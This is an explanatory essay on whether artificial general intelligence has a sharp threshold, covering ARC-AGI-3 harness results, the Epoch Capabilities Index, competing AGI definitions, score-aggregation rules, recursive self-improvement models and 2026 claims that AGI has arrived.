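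This calculation shows that anyone who calls Astra's score a jump must first say what smooth progress would have looked like. It doesn't prove that the progress was smooth, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score in early July is well below the trend, and a few points from competing companies can't establish a curve.

ARC Prize also observed something that suggests a real, though smaller, threshold. It had expected models to need many more actions than people even in the games they could solve. Instead, once a model seemed to understand how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a human, a pattern ARC Prize described as "binary-like". If understanding a game is close to all-or-nothing, the overall score partly measures how many games a model has understood, so it can rise gradually even though the model comes to understand each game suddenly.

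The test may also have become easier to prepare for. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a Witness puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. If a general ability had crossed a threshold, scores on the two benchmarks should have changed together, and they didn't.

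### The composite index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. The rise between the two models was about 15 points a year, so there was no obvious break in the trend.

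An index that combines many tests can easily hide a jump in one ability. If an index were the plain average of 40 tests, and the score on one test rose by 60 points while the others stayed the same, the index would rise by only 1.5 points. Epoch's method is more complicated, but it also combines tests on which progress is uneven. For example, Astra scored a record 170 on the index's mathematics scale but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

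So both results can be true, because Astra can be far better than its predecessors at learning unfamiliar games without being equally far ahead in general. Two models can also perform equally well in general but differ on these games. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, yet Faisal gives their scores on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness as 70.3% and 81.2%.

A steady index can hide sudden changes in a few abilities, just as the combined count of murky lakes can hide sudden changes in individual lakes. But it is evidence against the claim that a release in 2026 suddenly made models better at everything.

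### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same games on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage Astra's memory.

On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. When the record of a game gets too long, the adapter shortens it by *compaction*, which keeps a condensed version. ARC Prize tested both harnesses with the model set to do different amounts of reasoning:

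| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. On the Standard harness, its score rose steeply overall with reasoning effort, although "low" did worse than "none". With the adapter, its score was almost flat across the settings.

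OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

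OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports him saying that general settings open to every customer are fair, but software built for the benchmark is not. An earlier experiment shows why he distinguishes the two. With a harness made by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the ability came from the people who wrote the harness.

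The Standard harness measures how well a model does when it has to manage its own notes, while the adapter lets it use the memory its developer designed for it. Neither score is wrong, but mixing them exaggerates the change between models. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a gap of about 92 points. On the Standard harness, the gap is about 55 points.

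The difference between harnesses has persisted. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter, only 0.1 points more than GPT-6 Astra, because there was almost no room left to improve. On the Standard harness, it gained 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra.

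## What would a general-intelligence threshold measure?

The 1,001 men can be put in a single order because they are compared only by height. AI systems differ in several abilities, and one system can be better at some and worse at others. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's mathematics scale and behind it on software engineering. Nobody can say which is more generally intelligent without first deciding how much each ability counts. Until someone decides that, the systems don't form a sorites series, so there is no point in one where "AGI" could start to apply.

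The word "general" makes this harder. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight senses of "generality" in machine learning. A system might be general because it does many tasks, because people can train it for any task, or because it copes with tasks unlike those in its training data. They argue that sharing a word creates an "illusion of consensus" among people who want different things.

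### What goes on the axis

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", so a threshold based on this definition would count only abilities that somebody would pay for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use a similar definition because it emphasises measurable performance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that defining AGI this way reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones.

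It also leaves open how to add up the work. Suppose office work takes 40% of all paid hours and earns 55% of all wages, and an AI outperforms people at all of it and at nothing else. The AI does most of the valuable work if we count wages, but not if we count hours. Now suppose competition from the AI halves the wages for office work, and other wages stay the same. Office work then accounts for 27.5 of every 72.5 units of wages, or 38%, so the AI no longer qualifies by wages either, even though its abilities haven't changed.

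*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs compared with people who have the relevant skill, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A chess program has great depth and hardly any breadth. Among general systems, an "Emerging AGI" is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent AGI" matches at least the median skilled adult on a wide range of mental tasks. Aguilera Briones writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that this second level is the one that fits what most people had previously meant by AGI.

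François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, measures intelligence by learning instead of performance. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If two systems end up equally good at a game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves for this reason.

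Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed a fourth measure in 2025, based on a theory that psychologists use to classify human mental abilities. They divided cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory. A system that scores 100% has the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines a "minimal AGI" as a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. A "full AGI" could also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would first require the system to pass a large set of typical human tasks. Teams with full access to it would then have to search for a weak point for months without finding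 one.

In December 2025 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, with full AGI following three to six years later. Inc. Russia reported in late November 2026 that he had raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 to 65%, after AI had helped researchers with several results in mathematics and physics. These results are closer to the achievements he requires of a full AGI than to what people typically do. So they are indirect evidence about minimal AGI, because an AI that helps produce them could still fail at something almost everyone finds easy.

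Aguilera Briones says that the DeepMind, Hendrycks and Chollet proposals measure three different quantities. For example, a bright ten-year-old learns new games quickly, so she does well by Chollet's measure, but hardly anyone would pay for her work. A machine with a vast stock of memorised skills and no ability to learn would do badly by Chollet's measure, but people would pay for its work. The child and the machine can't be ranked on a single scale of general intelligence.

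Forecasts also depend heavily on the target. Sarma and colleagues report that in a survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Only part of that 69-year gap reflects a considered difference between the two targets, since rewording a question about the same target can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

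Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim about AGI has no definite meaning until we specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. He also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI, if the new mix includes more of what the system can't do.

The first point is right, but the second is less of a worry when the threshold is an average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the tasks are replaced, the average can't fall by more than 0.01. A system with an average of 0.905 might slip below a pass mark of 0.90, but one with 0.97 would not. Small changes in the mix of tasks therefore matter only for systems that were already near the pass mark. A stricter rule that disqualifies a system for a single failure gives no such protection.

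### Endpoints and movable standards

In an influential 2007 paper, the linguist Christopher Kennedy described two kinds of adjective for properties that come in degrees. Relative adjectives, such as "tall" and "expensive", have a standard that depends on what is being compared. A 180 cm man is tall for a jockey but short for a professional basketball player. Absolute adjectives, such as "full" and "straight", usually take their standard from an end of the scale. A glass is full when it can hold no more, whatever other glasses are like.

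One sign of the difference is that a glass can be completely full, but nobody is completely tall. Another is that a glass isn't full if another glass is fuller, while a man can still be tall if another man is taller.

Definitions of AGI divide in the same way. The definition "there is no cognitive task at which people do better" has an endpoint. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defended a similar definition in January 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all". Hassabis included the creativity of Einstein and Mozart, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes.

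He has also suggested a test for the most demanding part. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

"Most economically valuable work" is instead a standard that moves. "Most" means more than half, which is exact enough, but the work people value changes with prices and technology. A system could therefore qualify in one decade and not in another without changing. The standard "as good as a skilled adult" would also move if adults became more skilled, perhaps by using AI.

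An endpoint makes the boundary sharper but not more important. Suppose people agree on a list of 10,000 tasks, and a system learns to match human performance on them one at a time. Exactly one task completes the list, just as exactly one added link makes a random network connected. That task might be as minor as folding a paper hat, and learning it need not change the system in any other important way. Completing the list would therefore be a sharp semantic boundary but not a natural threshold.

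It is also much easier to show that a system falls short of an endpoint than that it has reached it, because one task at which people do better refutes the claim, while no number of successes proves it. If testers try 1,000 tasks at random and the system matches people at all of them, they can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of tasks, which still allows nearly 3,000 failures in a million. Legg's months of searching are a sensible response, because people looking for weak points will find them faster than random sampling would, but the length of the search is still a stipulated line.

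Even words with endpoints, such as "full", leave some room for argument. People call a theatre full when two seats are empty, and they may likewise call a machine generally intelligent when it fails at two obscure tasks. The terms inside a definition can be vague too. Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices open: which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort to allow.

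| Definition | Standard | What remains vague |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Movable, since the value of work changes | Which work counts, how to weigh it, and how little supervision is "highly autonomous" |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Movable, since it depends on skilled adults | Who counts as skilled, and how wide a range of tasks is wide enough |
| Chollet | No fixed pass mark | How much earlier experience to allow for, and how efficient is efficient enough |
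| Hendrycks and co-authors | An endpoint, 100%, set by comparison with people | Who counts as well educated, and why the ten domains should count equally |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Close to an endpoint, since one weak point is enough to fail | Which tasks are typical, and which failures count as weak points |
| Hassabis | An endpoint | What counts as a cognitive capability, and how original an invention has to be |

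Each of these choices gives "AGI" a different precise meaning. Someone who makes all of them gets an exact definition, but also settles some of the most disputed questions by stipulation.

### Two systems with the same average

A *jagged profile* is a set of abilities that are far above human level in some domains and below it in others. To reduce such a profile to a single result, people need an *aggregation rule* for combining the scores from different domains, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the scores do.

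Suppose system A scores 0.70 in all ten domains of a test. System B scores 0.85 in eight domains and 0.10 in the other two.

| Rule | System A | System B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.10 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.55 | A |
| Number of domains above 0.80 | 0 | 8 | B |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.85 | B |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Low scores pull it down sharply, and a single zero makes it zero.

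Each of these rules is valid, but for a different purpose. If a job needs all ten abilities in turn, and the scores are independent chances of success, A finishes it 2.8% of the time and B only 0.27%. If a human colleague can handle B's two weak domains, B is the better assistant, because it succeeds 85% of the time in each of the others. The weakest domain should therefore matter more to a company that wants to replace an employee than to one that wants to help an employee.

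People use different rules in public arguments, usually without saying so. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman came close to a minimum rule when he predicted an AGI that would still be jagged, but whose "floor" would be high enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yann LeCun replied that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was judging AI by its strongest ability and LeCun by one of its weakest, so they could reach different verdicts even if they accepted all the same scores.

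The rule also affects whether progress looks sudden, as the choice of metric does on a single test. If a system improves from 0.79 to 0.81 in every domain, its mean rises by 0.02, but the number of domains above 0.80 goes from zero to ten. If B's two weak scores rise from 0.10 to 0.20, its mean rises from 0.70 to 0.72, but its geometric mean rises from 0.55 to 0.64.

### Can many dimensions make one order?

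The philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden have studied adjectives that depend on several dimensions, such as "healthy" and "intelligent". They compare combining the dimensions to combining votes. Each dimension gives a ranking, like a voter's ranking of candidates, and these rankings must be combined into an overall one.

Elections show how this can go wrong. Suppose three AI systems, X, Y and Z, have these rankings:

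- On memory, X is best, then Y, then Z.
- On reasoning, Y is best, then Z, then X.
- On vision, Z is best, then X, then Y.

System X can beat system Y in two domains out of three, while Y beats Z in two and Z beats X in two. If "more intelligent" means "better in most domains", then X is more intelligent than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X, so the three can't be ranked. The same problem arises in majority voting, with domains as the voters and systems as the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, no rule that uses only the voters' rankings can always give a consistent order while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single voter decides everything.

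Scores can avoid this because they show how far apart the systems are as well as which is ahead. But the scores have to be comparable across domains, and it is hard to say what makes 0.70 in memory equal to 0.70 in mathematics. Without a common scale, the difficulty of a single test can determine which system ranks as more intelligent. Suppose a harder test halves everyone's score in one domain. If B is strong in that domain, A's mean is 0.665 and B's is about 0.658, so A leads. If B is weak in it, A's mean is again 0.665 but B's is 0.695, so B leads.

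The geometric mean does better here, because halving both systems' scores in one domain reduces both results by the same proportion and can't change their order. That advantage doesn't justify how heavily the geometric mean penalizes weak domains.

In 2025 Fares Fourati objected that the ordinary mean used by Hendrycks and his co-authors lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He proposed a coherence-based score that averages over a range of means instead of choosing one level of severity. The range runs from the ordinary mean through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores most. System A gets 0.70 on all of them, so its score is 0.70. System B gets 0.70, 0.55 and 0.34 on those three means, and about 0.54 over the whole range.

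A large drop shows users that a system is uneven, which the plain mean hides. But someone still has to decide how much unevenness should lower the score. Including harsher means would lower B's score further, and someone who uses B only for its eight strong domains has no reason to lower it at all.

Some comparisons need no such decision. If one system is better than another in every domain, the mean, the minimum and the other rules for comparing A and B all rate it at least as good overall. We can therefore say that one system is definitely more intelligent than another if every reasonable rule puts it ahead. This gives only a partial order, in which A and B have no definite ranking. But a system that scores 0.99 in every domain would clearly do well under any of these rules, and one that scores 0.05 throughout would clearly do badly.

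### Does "AGI" still have a use?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She compares AGI to a cloud, which from far away looks like a single place that people can usefully point towards. In the early 2000s, when an AI system could read postcodes or filter spam but not both, "AGI" meant something obviously different, and the details didn't matter.

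Toner thinks the best AI systems now meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, uneven progress has led it to meet some before others. Three people can now discuss AGI while one means an existing chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation alone, and the third a conscious machine. She concludes that they don't notice they disagree because they are all using the same word.

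Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, drew a different lesson in June 2026. He argued that disagreement grows as we approach a vague boundary. The row of men shows why this is plausible. Nobody disputes that a man of two metres is tall. If 1% of people deny that a certain man is tall, two people chosen at random will disagree about him about 2% of the time. If 10% deny it, they will disagree 18% of the time, and if half deny it, 50% of the time. Once more than half deny it, disagreement falls again. So if AI is moving from clear non-cases of AGI towards borderline ones, we should expect disagreement to rise, and the rise doesn't prove that the term is meaningless.

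Irving's point is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the arguments that AGI was never a real target, but it is a weaker defence of the word. Disagreement can also rise because more people have joined the debate, or because companies have a financial interest in a particular answer. And the men in the row differ only in height, so people who disagree about the middle of the row will agree by the end of it. People who mean different things by "AGI" may not converge, because better scores may never persuade someone who requires consciousness.

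Toner is therefore right that speakers in 2026 should say which milestone they mean. She notes that people often use "AGI" to predict a phase change, a point after which the world will work differently. In that case, she recommends naming the milestone that would cause the change, such as AI that fully automates AI research.

### A threshold defined by a mechanism

All the definitions so far set a standard for what a system can do. Another approach is to look for a point where AI progress starts to behave differently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. This would be a natural threshold, like the point where each neutron in Fermi's pile produced more than one successor.

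Their basic loop has two steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Working against this, new ideas usually get harder to find. The loop sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve for each 1% increase in research effort;
- the percentage by which research effort increases for each 1% increase in AI capability;
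- the percentage by which capability increases for each 1% improvement in algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimated the third at about 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had almost no direct evidence for the second, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The result was 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

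Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

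This conclusion is fragile for two reasons. First, the 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. Second, the threshold is uncertain. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that rate in the same formula, with research effort still tripling, lowers the required gain to about 7.5% a point, so the 9% average would be enough. The paper's overall estimate is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging where AI was in September 2026.

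Newer evidence shows that progress has accelerated, but not that the acceleration sustains itself. METR, a research nonprofit, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

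METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain, and thought the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders can't examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

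Even a reliable doubling would not settle whether the loop had passed the threshold. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then helped no further, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point with a reproduction number for improvements, which compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the remaining problems have become. If an improvement makes later research 12% more productive while the next problems are 10% harder, the number is 12/10, or 1.2, and the effects of small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next.

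In Burtsev's model, extra money and staff can make progress fast while the number is still below 1. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices a change, because amplification is slow near the threshold and each new generation of AI takes time to build. The crossing doesn't have to happen at any particular level of ability, and it may not happen inside a single company. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one.

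Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the loop doesn't depend on the units in which people measure capability, which gives a mechanism threshold an important advantage over a pass mark. If Epoch made each point on its index half as large, each point would add about half as much to research productivity, but the required gain per point would halve too. A pass mark of 90% does depend on the test, because more systems score above it when the test is easier.

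"Greater than 1" is exact, but the threshold is still vague because it is not always clear what counts as an outside input. For example, if a company buys more computers with the money its AI earns, whether the purchase is part of the loop depends on where people draw the loop's boundary. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* says that recursive self-improvement won't begin at one fixed time, but that it is still useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun.

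Companies can also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. Crossing it would show that progress had sped up by the amount the policy specifies, not that the loop had passed 1.

Passing 1 also wouldn't show that a machine had general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore keep getting better at mathematics, programming and its own design while improving slowly at work whose results are harder to check. The resulting system might change the world a great deal and still not meet Hassabis's definition, or even Legg's.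 Conversely, a machine could match people at every cognitive task without starting such a loop, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than its ability to find them.

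## Has any AI system crossed the threshold?

People have claimed since at least 2023 that AGI has arrived. Whether they are right depends partly on how they define AGI, and they don't always give a definition.

### The comparison with ENIAC

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, made one of the earliest detailed claims that AI had crossed the threshold. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared models such as ChatGPT with ENIAC, a 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could repeat instructions and choose between them, so engineers could program it for many kinds of jobs, which they couldn't do with its predecessors. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig predicted that people would eventually see the language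 models of 2023 in the same way, as much worse than their successors but already general.

The definition behind this claim is reasonable competence across a very wide range of tasks, including ones that nobody trained the system to do. The models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images as well as text, and use dozens of languages. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought it especially important that a model could learn a new task from a description or a few examples. Unlike a chess program, which does only what its engineers had in mind, a language model can attempt anything a user can describe.

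They also wrote that general intelligence is continuous, citing the argument by Schaeffer and his colleagues that smoother metrics remove apparent jumps. This can still be compatible with their claim that the models had crossed a threshold if the range of tasks a system can attempt widened abruptly while the quality of its work improved gradually.

But if so, the comparison with ENIAC is weaker than it seems. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough memory, so it only needs more speed and memory. Nobody has shown that scaling up a model that can attempt any task is enough to make it do every task well. The models of 2023 still made simple arithmetic mistakes, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted. They were general in that they could attempt nearly any task, which is roughly what DeepMind's researchers meant by "Emerging AGI", the level of an unskilled person.

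### A cascade of evidence

In February 2026 four academics from philosophy, linguistics and computer science made a more ambitious claim in the journal Nature. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) started from the common idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They treated general intelligence as a matter of degree and wrote that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They didn't think this mattered much, because people can recognise clear cases without an exact threshold, for example that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

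Their argument is that we should judge machines as we judge one another. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands something. We listen to her and watch her solve problems, and after a while general intelligence is the best explanation of what we see. No single test settles it, but evidence accumulates. Erika Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three tiers into which they sorted this evidence:

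1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

Chen and his colleagues held that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers. On the first tier, another group at the same university had found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of their tests, more often than they picked the actual humans. Chen's group argued that it would be unfair to demand the third tier from a machine, since most people never reach the second and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

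The Nature article also answered a long list of objections, including these three:

- **Language models have no bodies.** The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and his disability didn't make him less intelligent.
- **They act only when somebody asks them to.** So did the Oracle of Delphi, if we imagine it as a source of accurate answers, and such an oracle would still be intelligent.
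- **They need far more examples than a child does.** A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year.

The third answer works only for people who measure intelligence by performance. Chollet measures it by how efficiently a system learns, so by his measure the master who needed one year is the more intelligent of the two, other things being equal.

Philosophers who replied on Daily Nous found similar gaps in the other answers. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defined general intelligence by what humans can do, then called it an anthropocentric bias to require abilities that need a body. Will Conner, who said he was no expert, thought an oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, because generality may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them as circumstances change. A definition based on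 "almost all cognitive tasks" therefore needs to specify whether choosing what to do next is one of them.

### Does it matter how the machine does it?

A deeper objection is that behaviour alone can't show that a system is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a gigantic look-up table that lists a good reply to everything anyone could type. It would pass any test of conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent.

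Such a table is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 25 words. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, that would leave 10⁸⁸, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this and says it is beside the point, because he only wants to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. He is right about that, but Chen and his colleagues were looking for the best explanation, not a guarantee. A table with more entries than the observable universe has atoms is a very bad explanation of how a real machine works.

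Maudlin makes a better argument, using an analogy with fruit. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours, while companies trained language models to produce text like ours. Fluent answers are therefore weaker evidence of intelligence when they come from a machine, though this doesn't show that the models are only imitations.

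*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, is a longer version of a reply they published in Nature. It describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

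This difference is real, and it matters to anyone who wants to rely on the models. It shows that matching people's final answers isn't enough. It doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong thing to look at, because the researchers found the difference by looking at behaviour more carefully.

Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an economist's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. Firms can be slow to adopt useful things, so low returns are poor evidence of what the models can do. They also say that AI's successes on open mathematical problems came mostly from searching and recombining known techniques. That was a reasonable reading at the start of 2026, before the much larger results later that year.

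Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already taken the opposite view of mechanisms. They accept the criticism that a certain kind of machine won't pass a good test, because anyone can check it, but they reject the criticism that a machine that passes still doesn't count because of how it was built. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, insists on separating what intelligence is from how we detect it. Test results are direct samples of intelligence if it is the ability to do things, but only clues to it if it is a certain kind of inner process.

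I doubt that more test results can settle this dispute, since the two sides disagree about what the results would be evidence *for*.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, also avoids the dispute, by treating human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

### The argument from jobs

In early 2026, some people on X were saying that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. Benjamin Todd replied in *Do we already have AGI?* that they weren't AGI by the most prominent definitions. He approached the question by considering what people would pay for.

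He took OpenAI's definition to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and they clearly didn't. He also rejected the comparison with randomly chosen people, which makes AI look good because most people can't win a mathematics olympiad. Employers hire an accountant to do accounts, not a random person, so the AI has to do better than the accountant.

Todd listed several things that he thought AI still did worse than almost anyone:

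- managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding its way around by sight, including on some simple websites
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it
- learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be

Todd argues that some of the gaps look like gaps in skill, contrary to the common reply that the models have enough raw intelligence and only lack the right software around them. Todd adds that if nobody has built that software yet, nobody has built AGI yet either. This seems right for anyone who wants to know what a system can do now. The results with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software can matter, but also that somebody has to make it.

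One weakness of the argument from jobs is that employers may prefer a person for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, the law may require a human signature, or customers may like to talk to a human. Todd allows for this by setting aside work whose value depends partly on a person doing it. Another weakness is that his list of the models' shortcomings dates from early 2026. He mentioned that they couldn't beat children at Pokémon, but by September a model was playing unfamiliar games very well, though that doesn't show it could handle a practical task such as getting a bathroom decorated.

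### September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said that AGI had come without one big moment. The AGI Society also quoted him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." These statements are consistent, just as a man can be clearly bald although nobody can name the day it happened. Soon afterwards, Jensen Huang said more bluntly that AGI had arrived.

Because neither of them gave a definition or a test, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It concluded that no test is generally accepted. The older proposals include the Turing test; the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it creates something its designers can't explain; and an employment test based on human jobs. For the first two, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. For other proposed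 abilities, there were no direct results for Astra.

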